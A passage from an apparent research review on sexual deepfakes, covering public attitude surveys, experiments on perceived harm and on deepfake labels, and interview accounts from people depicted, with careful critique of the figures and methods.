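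Labelling a sexual deepfake as fake seems to help little. In a 2021 study by Kugler and Pace, labels reduced the harm that adults saw in non-sexual deepfakes but not in sexual ones. Some teenagers in Thorn's survey, however, thought the harm depended on whether viewers believed the image was real.

In Brigham's study, men's odds of giving a more accepting answer about making a video or sharing it privately were more than twice those of other respondents. The differences for posting it publicly, passing it on and seeking it out were too small to be sure of in a sample of this size.

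Brigham and colleagues also asked respondents questions from an established questionnaire about sexual consent. Those who thought it important to establish consent before sex were less accepting of making and sharing the videos. Respondents who objected to sharing or seeking out real intimate images without consent were much less accepting of doing the same with artificial videos, which suggests that people apply similar standards to both.

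### The "one in four" claim

A much-quoted British figure seems to show that condemnation is less widespread. In April 2025 Crest Advisory, a crime and justice consultancy, surveyed 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales for the police. *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes* (Desroches, Hull and colleagues, 2025), a summary published that November, reports that around 25% of respondents either thought it legally and morally acceptable to make, sell, share or view a sexual deepfake without the consent of the person depicted, or felt neutral about it.

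The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which represents senior British police officers, announced the result the same day in *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025). It reported that one in four people felt there was "nothing wrong with" creating and sharing such images, or felt neutral about it. Jacob Paul began his article on the radio station LBC's website by stating that one in four people think there is nothing wrong with sharing them. He mentioned the neutral answers only later, so anyone who read just the opening would have thought a quarter of the public approved.

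The NPCC gives separate figures for one of the survey's scenarios, in which someone makes an intimate deepfake of their partner and tells them about it, then shows it to other people after an argument. Thirteen per cent of respondents said that this behaviour should be both legally and morally acceptable, and nine per cent were neutral. A neutral answer might mean that the respondent saw nothing wrong, had no opinion or thought it depended on the details.

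Even 13% is surprisingly high, because people in other studies condemn sharing most, and this person seems to be doing it out of spite. Some respondents may have answered carelessly. About half of the roughly 100 who said they had been depicted in a sexual deepfake also said they had reported it to the police. According to the NPCC, only 4% of people who report abuse to the Revenge Porn Helpline, a British support service, have also gone to the police. The two groups differ, but the gap is large enough to cast some doubt on the survey's answers.

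The sample matched the population in gender, age, ethnicity and region, and the NPCC called it nationally representative. But Crest Advisory wrote in a submission to Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that the study's design made it inappropriate to generalise the results to the wider population.

In the same survey, 92% of respondents agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful. If both figures are right, at least 17% of respondents thought the images were harmful but still accepted or felt neutral about people making, sharing, viewing or selling them. Some may have thought the harm was minor. Most respondents thought being the victim of a sexual deepfake was less harmful than being the victim of several other offences, including phone theft.

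Those who found the behaviour acceptable were more likely to be men under 45, to watch pornography, to feel positive about AI and to agree with statements the researchers considered misogynistic. Desroches and colleagues worry about a group of young men who see no harm in sexual deepfakes. The survey supports the idea that such a group exists, but the 25% also includes people who were neutral and people outside that group.

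### Whose harm people recognise

Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, tested whether people take the harm less seriously for some victims than for others. In November 2024 they showed each of 1,925 American, British and Australian adults a full-frontal nude picture of a Black, East Asian or white woman or man.

Eaton and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that someone had taken a clothed photograph from a person's social media page, used an app to undress the person and posted the result on the same platform. Respondents knew that the picture was entirely AI-generated and that the person did not exist. They then rated blame, responsibility and harm from 1 to 5, separately for making and sharing the image.

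The three women had the same body apart from skin tone, and the three men shared another body in the same way, but all six faces were different. Eaton and colleagues had tried to change only the skin tone of the faces, but the results did not look realistic. In a test with 510 other people, the final pictures also differed in apparent age, attractiveness and realism. Adjusting for these differences did not change the main findings.

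Respondents thought the women suffered more harm than the men, with average ratings of 4.17 and 4.04 for making the image and 4.22 and 4.07 for sharing it. The gap is small, and the ratings for men were also high. The gap could still affect whether friends or police take a man seriously, and in surveys men report being depicted more often than women.

The respondent's own gender made a bigger difference. Men rated the harm of making the image 3.98 on average, compared with 4.23 among women, and this gap was about the same whether the image showed a man or a woman. Men also held the maker slightly less responsible than women did.

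Eaton and colleagues report that men and women did not differ significantly in how much they blamed the person depicted. But the average blame scores for sharing were 2.61 among men and 2.34 among women, a gap that should be significant in a sample this large. One of the published numbers may be wrong.

The depicted person's race had no overall effect on any of the ratings. Eaton and colleagues had predicted that Americans would see less harm to a Black woman because of stereotypes that date back to slavery. American respondents did rate the harm of making the image lower for the Black woman (3.78 on average) than for the East Asian woman (4.05) or the white woman (4.11). Race made no significant difference to their ratings for sharing, blame or the maker's responsibility, or to any ratings by British or Australian respondents.

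The evidence for this effect is limited. Only one picture represented each group, so Americans may have been reacting to something about that particular face. But British and Australian respondents saw the same face, and it would probably have affected them too. Eaton and colleagues suggest that respondents in those two countries may have guessed the study was about race and tried harder not to appear prejudiced.

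Some of the same researchers later wrote in *There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) that respondents saw Black women as less harmed than Asian or white women. They did not mention that this applied only to Americans and only to making the image.

Overall, Americans also blamed the person depicted more than the other respondents did (2.58 for making, compared with 2.26 in the United Kingdom and 2.32 in Australia), held the maker less responsible and saw less harm. Eaton and colleagues suggest that greater conservatism or the lack of an American law against making the images might explain this, but they tested neither idea.

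Respondents in the experiment rated sharing only 0.03 to 0.05 points more harmful than making on average, which is weak support for the idea that people consider sharing much worse. The gap may be small because every respondent read that someone had already posted the image. Henry and colleagues instead used cases in which the maker kept the image for personal use.

### What people want the law to do

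Polls show strong support for legal action against both makers and platforms. Ipsos surveyed 1,088 British adults aged 18 to 75 just after X restricted Grok's image editing (*Social media polling January 2026*, 2026). Williams (2024), in *Poll*, reports a survey of 1,136 registered American voters.

| Poll | Proposal | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, January 2026 | Make it illegal to create or request intimate images of people with AI without their consent | 77% | 6% |
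| Ipsos, January 2026 | Fine social media companies that allow users to share these images | 73% | 6% |
| Ipsos, January 2026 | Ban platforms that allow users to share them | 67% | 12% |
| Williams, September 2024 | Criminal penalties for people who create or share the images | 56% | 15% |
| Williams, September 2024 | Hold platforms legally accountable if they don't remove the images once notified | 86% | 7% |

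In the Ipsos poll, 23% of respondents did not support a law against making or requesting the images, close to Crest Advisory's 25%. Only 6% of respondents opposed the law, and the rest of the 23% were neutral or unsure. A headline that combined these groups would again have made opposition look several times larger than it was.

Women were more likely than men to support the law (81% compared with 72%) and a ban on platforms (72% compared with 62%). They differed little on fines. At least 58% of Labour, Conservative and Reform UK voters supported each of the three measures.

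The Ipsos question mentioned images of children as well as adults, which probably increased support. YouGov asked about the two separately in another British poll at the time of the Grok controversy. According to its *AI tools should not be allowed to make undressed images say Britons*, 96% thought AI companies should not be allowed to generate "undressed" images of children, and 87% said the same about adults. Only 5% thought such images of adults were acceptable. Fewer people, 72%, wanted to stop AI tools from generating any realistic images of public figures.

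Differences in wording may explain much of why American voters seem keener to punish platforms than makers. The question about makers used the phrase "nonconsensual AI-generated intimate imagery", while the one about platforms used "sexually explicit digital forgeries". Williams tested both phrases in a third question, about whether platforms should have to remove the images immediately after a report. With the first phrase, 77% said yes and 19% were unsure, compared with 87% and 9% with the second. Few people said no to either version, so the clearer phrase seems mainly to have helped people who hadn't understood the question.

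The two questions also offered different answers. The one about makers offered "yes", "no" and "not sure", and nearly a third of voters were unsure. The one about platforms let people agree "somewhat", and a quarter did. A voter with mild doubts could therefore count as a supporter on the platform question but as unsure on the maker question. For the same reasons, the gap between 56% in the United States and 77% in Britain doesn't show how far the two countries differ.

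In the United States, too, large majorities of both Democrats (87%) and Republicans (80%) wanted platforms to have to remove unauthorised deepfakes, according to Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds*. The survey covered deepfakes of every kind, so it can't show whether people want stricter rules for sexual ones.

People can support making something illegal without knowing the existing law. Only 14% of respondents to Crest Advisory's survey were aware of the current legislation on deepfakes. When Ipsos asked whether making the images should be illegal, Parliament had already passed a law against it, though it was not yet in force.

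### Opinions and behaviour

Attitude surveys can't show how many people would make, share or view a sexual deepfake if they had the chance. In the three-country survey, respondents strongly condemned the images, yet 18% said they had deliberately viewed one. Some of those viewers may have thought that viewing them was acceptable, or at least acceptable when they showed celebrities, while others may have disapproved and looked anyway.

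Men in that survey were more than three times as likely as women to say they had viewed one, but in Brigham's study men were not clearly more tolerant of seeking out the videos. A larger sample might have found a difference. Men may also watch more often for reasons largely unrelated to what they consider acceptable. Brigham's respondents were also judging videos of themselves, and someone who would hate to appear in one may still watch one of somebody else.

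Asking people what they intend to do is more direct, but the answers are still hard to interpret. In Crest Advisory's survey, 79 people said they had made a deepfake of some kind, and 34% (about 27 people) had made a sexual one of someone they knew. Another 182 had never made a deepfake but said they would, and 51 of these wanted to make a sexual one of someone they knew. Nobody checked later whether they did. Some would probably never have tried, and other respondents who would have made one may not have admitted it.

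Surveys that question people only once also can't show why misogynistic views and acceptance of sexual deepfakes are linked. Men who hold such views may be more willing to make the images, but men who have already made or watched them may adopt more lenient views to justify themselves, as some of the makers in the Australian interviews seemed to do. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to measure people's attitudes before they first used the tools and then record what they did.

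## The harms that people depicted report

Most adults think sexual deepfakes are harmful, but few know of any that depict them. The most detailed first-hand accounts come from 15 Australians, 11 women and four men, whom Flynn and colleagues interviewed in addition to the ten makers. Each had been the target of a fake sexual image or of a threat to make or share one. The researchers' article on the effects, published in October 2026, quotes ten of the women and none of the men, so it covers women's experiences more fully than men's.

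Interviews like these can show that people suffer certain effects and blame the images for them, but not how common the effects are. They also can't show how long the effects last, because the researchers spoke to each person only once. They can't show how the same people would have fared without the images either, though this matters more for some effects than for others. Taylor (the researchers changed all the names) learned that one of her managers was following a fake OnlyFans page in her name, which could not have happened without the page. Stella became depressed and drank heavily, which may have been due to the images, to how the man behind them had treated her, or to both.

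### Finding out

Some people learn about the images from the person responsible. A man sent Stella fake pictures of herself and insisted they were real. *Deepfake Abuse and Gendered Digital Creative Violence* (Arora, Miranda Mora and Zarzycka, 2026) describes a Mexican woman whose abuser downloaded ordinary pictures from her social media accounts, altered them and texted her the next day to taunt her. Others find out by chance, like the streamer who learned from the news that a website had images of her.

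Poppy told Flynn's team that she felt violated, exposed and betrayed. She was also in shock, because this was "not something that you ever consider". People who have sent a nude picture to a partner may already have worried about losing control of it, but a sexual deepfake can appear without such warning because the person shown may never have taken an intimate picture.

Researchers hear only from people who have found out that a deepfake of them was made or threatened. First-hand accounts therefore probably over-represent images that were widely shared and images made by hostile people, who want their targets to know.

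### Not knowing who has seen it

People who know that a deepfake of them exists usually want to know who else has seen it, and often they can't find out. Kim said the "unknown stuff" was as bad as the image itself. She couldn't prove the image had been shared, so she couldn't get it taken down. Ashanti knew her image had reached a few people and assumed somebody had saved it.

A threat can cause similar fear before anyone has shared or even made an image. Zara described "really bad anxiety" because of "the constant potential" that someone would share an image of her. According to Flynn and colleagues, this anxiety affected people's everyday decisions, how they presented themselves and how they dealt with others.

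The anxiety caused by a threat to post an image continues because the person who made the threat could carry it out tomorrow or in five years, and a month in which nothing happens doesn't show that he has given up. Once someone has posted an image, the person depicted can at least begin to learn who saw it and how they reacted.

AI also makes such threats harder to dismiss, because a blackmailer can now make a fake nude from a photograph of someone's face. Previously, someone who had never taken a nude picture could assume the threat was a bluff. Paying the blackmailer to delete an image gives little protection, because he can make another in minutes.

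Flynn and colleagues compare this state to continuous traumatic stress, a concept psychologists developed for people living with political or collective violence. Unlike post-traumatic stress, which is a reaction to a danger that has passed, continuous traumatic stress occurs while the danger is still present, so staying on guard is a reasonable response. The comparison fits what Zara and Kim said, but it is the researchers' interpretation, not a clinical diagnosis.

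### How family, colleagues and officials react

Kim said that "stuff gets around" in the small town where she lives. Her mother started getting messages, and Kim was embarrassed that her mother had to see it all. Ashanti had to involve her parents, which affected the family's relationships. Some people thought Taylor had chosen to sell sexual images. When she told the manager who followed the fake page that it wasn't hers, he said he had thought it was a "side hustle".

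Some people also blame themselves. Stella said she felt like "part of it" rather than a victim, and that she had made the man's behaviour "sort of mine as well".

Arora and colleagues studied how relatives and officials in Mexico respond to image-based sexual abuse. In 2025 they interviewed six women aged 19 to 34 who had experienced it, along with two lawyers, two campaigners and two academics. Only two of the women had appeared in sexual deepfakes, and readers can't tell from the quotations which two. The study is therefore better evidence about responses to image-based sexual abuse in general than to deepfakes.

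Several women said that parents or male friends told them to play down what had happened. One woman's mother advised her to ignore the man's messages and act as if she didn't care, which was hard because they kept arriving without warning. Another woman made her case public and noticed that only one of her male cousins shared it with the other men in the family. Strangers also supported her, and some did more for her than close friends did.

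Some officials responded worse. When one woman went to the public prosecutor's office, it first advised her to post pictures of her face and not her body, and to avoid sharing her location. Posting only her face would give her little protection from a sexual deepfake, because the maker needs a picture of her face. Another account describes prosecutors who lost a USB drive containing sensitive evidence and casually asked for a second copy.

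Mexico has had a federal law against digital sexual violence, including fabricated images, since 2021. But Arora and colleagues report that about 95% of the 3,205 investigations opened in Mexico City between 2020 and 2024 never reached the judicial stage. Those investigations cover every kind of digital sexual violence, and some may have stalled for reasons other than prosecutors' attitudes.

Arora and colleagues suggest that fabrication may also reduce blame, so that people depicted in deepfakes blame themselves less and are more willing to report. A lawyer told them that relatives rarely go with women to file a complaint because they blame the woman for taking the pictures, an accusation they can't make if she took no intimate pictures. The argument is plausible, but two women are too few to test it. Stella blamed herself even though her images were fake, and relatives can still criticise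 a woman for posting ordinary photographs or trusting the wrong man.

### The burden of proving that an image is fake

Much of what these women describe could also happen with real images, but Flynn and colleagues treat the burden of proving that an image is fake as one of the main harms specific to sexual deepfakes.

Part of the difficulty is proving that an image is fake. Talia asked, "how do you prove that it's not real?", and Zara expected it to be "your word against theirs". Stella didn't want to explain the pictures to a male police officer and couldn't see how the police would establish that they weren't of her. The most direct method would be to compare the pictures with her body, which would be another intrusion. A fake nude usually keeps the face and background of the original photograph, so the clothed version can show that it is fake, but the person depicted has to recognise and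 find that version first. If someone has generated the whole scene with AI, there may be no original to find.

Talia, Zara and Stella mostly described conversations they feared, whereas Taylor and Emilia had to correct people. Emilia said sorting it out was emotionally hard because "no one knew that it was a fake photo". The fear alone can do harm if it stops someone from asking for help.

A convincing denial may not undo the damage. Flynn and colleagues cite experiments in which some people kept believing or relying on a deepfake after learning it was fake.

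The man who sent Stella the pictures took advantage of this. He told her that the pictures showed her and that nobody else would know whether this was true. Flynn and colleagues call this gaslighting, a form of manipulation that makes people doubt their own judgment. Stella said she knew the pictures weren't of her, but the man could still have power over her as long as she thought he could deceive other people.

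People depicted may also have to convince those who believe the image that it is fake, and those who know it is fake that it still matters. Doing one can make the other harder, because some people will treat proof that the image is fake as proof that nobody was hurt. The reverse happened in one of the Reddit threads that Le and Döring studied, where some commenters took a man's panic as a sign that the videos of him were real.

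The burden of proving that an image is fake probably depends on how realistic it is. Few people would ask for proof that an obvious cartoon or a crude paste-up is fake. A realistic nude of a private person is easier to believe, especially if it appears on a page with her name and ordinary photographs. Even a reasonably careful person could have believed, as Taylor's manager did, that the page was hers.

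### Trying to have it removed

Ashanti would have liked help making sure the image was "completely gone", but she thought nobody could guarantee that once several people had received it. Platforms can't delete the copies that people have saved on their own phones, so removing a post may limit how many more people see the image without ending the fear that it will come back.

A Mexican campaigner told Arora and colleagues that platforms generally remove intimate images, which their rules forbid, but often take too long. Posts that disappear after 24 hours may be gone before the platform responds, and the campaigner said there was no link to save for a later complaint. A woman may therefore need to keep a copy of an image she wants deleted.

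Many people never report what happened. In *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) found that 38.8% of people in the ten-country survey who had experienced image-based sexual abuse of any kind had reported it, to a platform or elsewhere. Another 14.3% had told someone without reporting it, 30.9% had told nobody, and the rest chose not to answer.

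Some people don't seek help for reasons other than shame or distress. Umbach and colleagues describe an earlier American study in which about 73% of those affected had not turned to anyone for help. Common reasons included embarrassment and fear, but also "it didn't bother me" and a lack of time.

### Work, relationships and life online

Several of the Australian women worried that the images would affect their careers. Ashanti had applied for a job that involved background checks and wondered how she would explain such an image to "a person in corporate life". She could also imagine someone finding it in 20 years and using it against her. Kim worked with children and feared that someone would report her as unsuitable.

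None of the women quoted said she had lost a job or failed to get one, though an applicant might not know if an employer had rejected her because of an image. The effects on work they described were mainly worry and awkwardness, which are real harms but different from losing income.

Some women described effects on their trust in others that they were already experiencing. Paige said she had been single for a very long time and was wary of partners who wanted a photograph of her, because she wondered what they would do with it. One of the Mexican women said she no longer trusted men, including her boyfriend.

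Many participants also made themselves less visible. Kim left social media and group chats, and became anxious about being in a room with other people. Stella mostly sent photographs privately to close friends and family because she feared someone cruel would get hold of them. In Mexico, one woman stayed off social media for a year, apart from posts about her case, and said she would never upload pictures of her baby. Another checked who had viewed her posts and blocked every profile she didn't recognise, about 200 of them. A third began wearing sweaters and trousers instead of shorts and loose tops because she didn't want people to notice her.

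These precautions may give people back some control, but they also cut them off from friends, public discussion and sometimes work.

Some women feared for their physical safety. Ashanti thought that men who saw the images might believe she was sexually available and approach her. Kim received threats that someone would come to her workplace, have her beaten up or kill her mother.

When deepfakes come with threats, it is hard to isolate the effect of the images. *Countless strangers wanted Caitlin dead for doing a 'good deed'* (Delaney, 2026) describes the abuse of Caitlin Roper, a campaigner in Perth, Australia. Her organisation had persuaded payment companies to pressure online game stores, which then removed hundreds of games with sexual content. For eight months, strangers sent her deepfakes that showed her in sex acts or being tortured and murdered. They also sent death and rape threats,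 and published her and her colleagues' home addresses. She would have had good reason to be afraid even without the deepfakes, though the images probably made the threats more vivid.

### How many people report an effect

In the three-country survey, almost 87% of the people who had experienced AI-generated image-based abuse reported at least one effect on their lives, according to Xinhua. These included effects on their health and well-being, relationships, work or finances. About 500 of the 7,231 respondents had experienced this abuse, so roughly 440 reported an effect.

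Someone who argued with a partner and someone who had to leave a job would both count as reporting "at least one effect". The figure also combines people whose images someone made, shared or threatened to share. It shows that most people who knew they were targets noticed some consequence, but not how many suffered a serious or lasting one. As in the interviews, people judged for themselves whether the abuse had caused the effect. Respondents who falsely said they had been targets could also have invented an effect.

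Women reported more negative reactions and effects than men, including fear for their safety and effects on their mental and physical health. But most of the 87% who reported an effect were men, because 10.2% of men and only 3.8% of women reported experiencing the abuse. If the sample had about as many men as women, nearly three quarters of the victims were men. Even if every female victim reported an effect, about 82% of the male victims must have done so too.

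Several things could explain why women report more harm than men. Women may have more reason to fear that a stranger who has seen the image will follow or attack them. Other people may also judge women more harshly for appearing in sexual images. The incidents may differ as well. If men more often learn about a fake when a friend shows it to them as a joke, and women more often learn about one because it has spread, women would report more harm even if both sexes reacted identically to the same event. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare women and men who had experienced similar incidents.

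### Comparison with real images

Research on real intimate images also reports most of the harms the Australian participants described, including anxiety, depression, shame, loss of trust, damaged relationships and trouble at work. Flynn and colleagues draw the ideas of "omnipresence" and "constancy" from a 2021 study of image-based sexual abuse by Clare McGlynn and several other researchers, which had 75 participants. The terms describe abuse that seems to be everywhere and never finally ends. Ashanti's belief that someone still had her image and Kim's fear of what she didn't know fit this description closely.

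Some of the similarity may come from the interview questions, which Flynn and colleagues based on earlier studies of abuse involving technology. They were therefore likely to ask about effects that researchers had already found. But the questions can't explain all of the similarity, because participants gave specific examples, such as Kim's mother getting messages.

The difference between women and men also resembles earlier findings. In the ten-country survey, women and men had experienced image-based sexual abuse at similar rates, but women reported greater harm. Most of those cases did not involve deepfakes.

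Reactions to real images vary more than the interviews might suggest. Umbach and colleagues cite an earlier survey led by Nicola Henry, in which 957 people described their most significant experience of image-based sexual abuse. Of these, 61.1% reported negative feelings, such as humiliation, anger or fear. The other 38.9% reported neutral or positive feelings, such as being fine, flattered or amused. More than half reported harm to their health and relationships, and over a third had experienced harassment as a result.

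The 61.1% can't be compared directly with the 87% in the survey on AI-generated images. The 61.1% are people whose feelings were negative, while the 87% are people who reported at least one effect in any of several areas of life. The second measure would probably give a higher number even if the two groups had suffered equally.

Two other studies compared people whose intimate images had been shared without their consent with people who had not experienced this. In one, affected women had significantly worse psychological well-being than other women, but there was no significant difference among men. In the other, affected women were more than twice as likely as other women to show depression, anxiety and general psychological problems. Affected men were over five times as likely as other men to show general problems, but no more likely to have depression or anxiety. Neither study tested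 sexual deepfakes, and some of the problems may have existed before the images were shared, because people with such problems may be easier targets.

Flynn and colleagues conclude that the harms of sexual deepfakes "extend beyond" those usually associated with real images. The interviews support this if it means that fabrication adds a different kind of harm, the burden of proving that an image is fake. They don't show that sexual deepfakes are worse overall, because Flynn's team recruited only people with experience of altered or fabricated images and had no separate group for comparing severity. Someone depicted in a real image may suffer in ways that Poppy and Taylor did not, for example because a partner exposed a private moment or because she can't truthfully deny that the picture shows her.

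## Harms that are often assumed but little tested

People depicted in sexual deepfakes can say how the images affected them, but many common claims go beyond these accounts. Some are about how viewers react, whether women leave public life, or whether a fake does as much damage as a real image. Reassuring claims, such as that a deepfake kept private harms nobody, have even less evidence behind them.

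### Whether fakes harm as much as real images

No study seems to directly compare people harmed by sexual deepfakes with people harmed by real sexual images. *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, a review of existing research, points to one reason. Researchers often treat sexual deepfakes as part of a wider category of abuse, or mix them with photoshopped pictures, which makes it hard to isolate results for deepfakes. The title of Flynn and colleagues' article, *There is nothing fake about the harm*, can easily be read as a claim that fakes hurt people as much as real images do. Both that claim and the opposite one, that a fake must hurt less because it exposes nothing real, seem untested.

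Existing data might allow a first comparison between the effects of deepfakes and those of other image-based sexual abuse. The ten-country survey asked people how such abuse had affected them, and a few hundred respondents reported a deepfake video while several thousand reported other kinds. But the two groups may differ in other ways. If ex-partners more often share real images and strangers more often make fakes, any difference in distress could come from the betrayal rather than the type of image. A better study would match people by who was responsible, how many others saw the image and whether viewers thought it was real. It would then ask both groups the same questions soon after the abuse and again a year later.

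### Suicide and lasting illness

The American Academy of Pediatrics warns that sexual deepfakes can, in some cases, lead to self-harm and suicidal thoughts. Flynn and colleagues also list suicide and suicidal thoughts among the harms that deepfakes share with other image-based sexual abuse, though the women they quote describe depression, anxiety and heavy drinking.

Much of the evidence for the most severe effects comes from research on real images. *Psychological Violence in Image-Based Sexual Abuse (IBSA)*, a review of 17 articles, includes interviews with 16 women whose intimate material others had shared. The women reported problems including depression, chronic stress and suicidal thoughts. Culture Reframed summarises a review of studies on young people, in which the most common outcomes were shock, fear and shame, and the most severe were post-traumatic stress disorder, panic attacks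 and suicidal thoughts. It is reasonable to expect that realistic fakes can have similar effects, but neither review shows how often they do.

Another survey covered 641 women in 119 countries who worked in human rights, activism or journalism. According to Newswav's *Online violence and deepfakes push women out of work, survey finds*, 24% had experienced anxiety and depression after online violence, and 13% said a doctor or other professional had diagnosed them with PTSD. Only 6% of the women, about 38, reported deepfakes or other manipulated images, so the health figures mostly reflect other kinds of online abuse.

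An inquest could find that a deepfake contributed to one person's suicide, which would show that this can happen, but measuring how much deepfakes raise the risk is much harder. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. A group of 1,000 people depicted in sexual deepfakes would then have about one suicide in ten years if the images had no effect, and still only about one a year if the images made suicide ten times as likely. Researchers would need health and death records for tens of thousands of people depicted, or would need to study suicidal thoughts and attempts, which are more common.

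Lasting illness is easier to study, because a few hundred people could be enough. One of the Australian women, Nora, said the abuse had a "very profound long-term effect". To find out how many others are affected this way, researchers could recruit people when they first contact a helpline and reassess them over several years. They would also need a comparison group and a record of participants' earlier health.

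### What viewers believe, and whether they think less of the person

Fisher (2026), in *How AI-generated sexual images cause real harm*, argues that these images can humiliate people and cause severe distress even when viewers know they are fake. The women interviewed for *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) feared that other people would treat a deepfake as evidence, and thought that women would face blame and social punishment even if everyone knew it was fake. Such fears about how others will react can do harm even if they are exaggerated, but researchers have to study viewers to learn whether the fears are accurate.

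Viewers are often bad at spotting deepfakes. Hedrih (2024), in *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*, describes a British study in which 21.6% of participants could pick out the one fake among five videos, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The study did not test sexual images, but it gives little reason to expect viewers to reliably recognise a realistic sexual deepfake.

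The most direct evidence on reputation comes from *AI-Generated Explicit Deepfakes Damage Politicians’ Perceived Leadership Competence, Trustworthiness and Electoral Prospects*, an American experiment with 1,904 participants. Participants saw a mock social media feed containing either explicit, private or ordinary images of an invented politician, who was a man for some participants and a woman for others. Those who saw the explicit deepfakes liked and trusted the politician less, thought them less competent and were less willing to vote for them.

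Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the images lowered the man's ratings more than the woman's. Sexual deepfakes could still harm women in politics more overall, because far more women than men appear in them. The experiment varied the image but not what participants knew about it, so it can't show whether people think less of someone when they know an image is fake.

Experiments with non-sexual videos have tested whether deepfakes still influence viewers who have been told they are fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed Americans a deepfake in which a fictional local official admits to taking a bribe. One group first read that the video was a deepfake. A comparison group saw a version in which slot-machine noise covered the incriminating words. In the warned group, 53% judged the official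 guilty because of what the video showed, compared with 12% in the comparison group. Some warned viewers may have ignored the warning, but 54% of the 52 who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it. Warned viewers also thought the official less suitable for a public job than the comparison group did.

The result may partly reflect the study's set-up. The official was fictional, so some participants may have accepted the official's guilt as part of the story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

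That objection doesn't apply to a study with real politicians. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports that a team led by Michael Hameleers showed more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults either a genuine speech or a deepfake. The American deepfake made Nancy Pelosi seem to sympathise with the people who stormed the Capitol, and the Dutch one showed a moderate politician giving an extreme speech against immigrants. Participants found the deepfakes much less believable than the real speeches, but their opinion of both politicians still fell, most of all among supporters. The effect had largely faded by the end of the week.

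In an experiment described by PsyPost, a high-quality deepfake about the Irish politician Simon Harris reduced participants' desire to vote for him by 23%, but deepfakes about another politician, Mary Lou McDonald, had no effect on voting intentions.

These studies make it plausible that a sexual deepfake can damage someone's reputation among people who know it is fake. But a fake speech makes people think about what a politician believes, whereas a fake nude may cause disgust, pity or sexual interest without changing any belief about the person. Viewers in the experiments were also strangers to the person shown. A colleague who knows the person may be less influenced by the image, or may find it harder to forget.

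An experiment could test this without harming anyone. Eaton and colleagues have already used nudes of people who don't exist, but none of their groups saw an ordinary photograph. Researchers could introduce a made-up person as a new colleague and show each participant either a clothed photograph, a nude presented as real or the same nude presented as fake. They could then ask participants whom they want to work with, and ask again a month later.

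### Whether a label or correction helps

Laws that require labels on AI-generated content, such as the European Union's AI Act, partly rely on the idea that people can disregard a fake once they know it is fake. The same experiments give this idea some support. When Clark and Lewandowsky repeated their experiment, 86% of the people who saw the fake confession without a warning relied on it, compared with 47% of those who read that this particular video was fake. In a third experiment, in which a vegan influencer seemed to admit she had been seen eating meat, a warning reduced the share who relied on the video from 88% to 56%.

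Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found the same pattern in a larger British sample. In their video, a fake witness accuses a local politician of a hit-and-run. A deepfake warning made participants less likely to think he was guilty, but they were still more likely to think so than people who had not seen the video.

Labels may be better at helping people remember that an image or video was fake than at changing how they feel about the person it shows. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* reports a study in which people watched labelled real and fake videos of Joe Biden. When later asked about statements from the deepfakes, they correctly recalled that the source was fake 93.8% of the time. Someone could remember just as reliably that a nude was fake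 and still think about it whenever they met the person it showed.

Studies disagree about whether a correction shown after a fake video repairs the reputation of the person depicted. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested fake videos that suggested an innocent politician was involved in a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. The videos damaged the politician's reputation whether they were made with AI or simpler editing, but a journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the damage and sometimes eliminated it. In the Hameleers study, fact-checks made people even more doubtful about the videos but didn't restore the politicians' reputations. This may be because many of those viewers already suspected a fake, so there was little false belief to correct. If so, a correction would help most when a sexual deepfake has fooled people and least when the damage has other causes.

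The evidence on labelling sexual deepfakes is less encouraging. Kugler and Pace found that labels did not reduce the harm onlookers saw in them, and nobody seems to have asked the people depicted whether a label on their own image helped. A platform could find out by comparing people whose images it labelled before removing them with people whose images it removed without a label, though it would be wrong to leave an image online for the sake of the comparison.

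False labels also do harm. When Clark and Lewandowsky falsely told people that a genuine confession was a deepfake, the share who relied on it fell from 90% to 66%. Someone who had shared a real intimate image could exploit the same doubt by claiming it was fake.

### Whether people will stop believing such images

If anyone can make a convincing nude of anyone, people might eventually assume that every such image is fake. A woman could then dismiss any nude of herself as fake, even a real one, without having to prove it.

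Some evidence suggests that general awareness of deepfakes makes people more cautious. Some participants in Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. They were no more likely than others to think the video was fake, but fewer of them relied on it (62%, compared with 86% without a warning).

General doubt would also affect true accusations. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found that politicians who falsely called a genuine video a deepfake were rated higher for leadership, because more people then thought the video was fake. Researchers call this benefit the "liar's dividend". A woman with a real recording of an assault might find it harder to convince people because they could think the recording was fake.

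The reassuring claim also assumes that the harm depends on viewers believing the deepfake is real. The Hameleers study suggests that it doesn't, at least for politicians' reputations. Rana Ayyub also received rape threats over a video that few people thought was real. Someone who is upset mainly because people she knows have looked at the image would be no less upset if they knew it was fake.

No single experiment can confirm the prediction, but researchers could show the same real and fake images to a new sample every year and record whether people believe them and what they think of the people shown. If people came to believe the images less but reputations suffered just as much, the spread of deepfakes would have solved only part of the problem.

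### Whether sexual deepfakes drive women out of public life

Journalists often state as fact that sexual deepfakes discourage women from taking part in politics. Wesolowski and Ali (2026), in *Fact check*, write that the trend "is discouraging women from political life", and Shukla (2024), in *Deepfakes and Elections*, describes deepfakes of women as part of an effort to drive them out of politics. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) reports that people have also used sexual deepfakes to silence activists who campaign against sexual violence.

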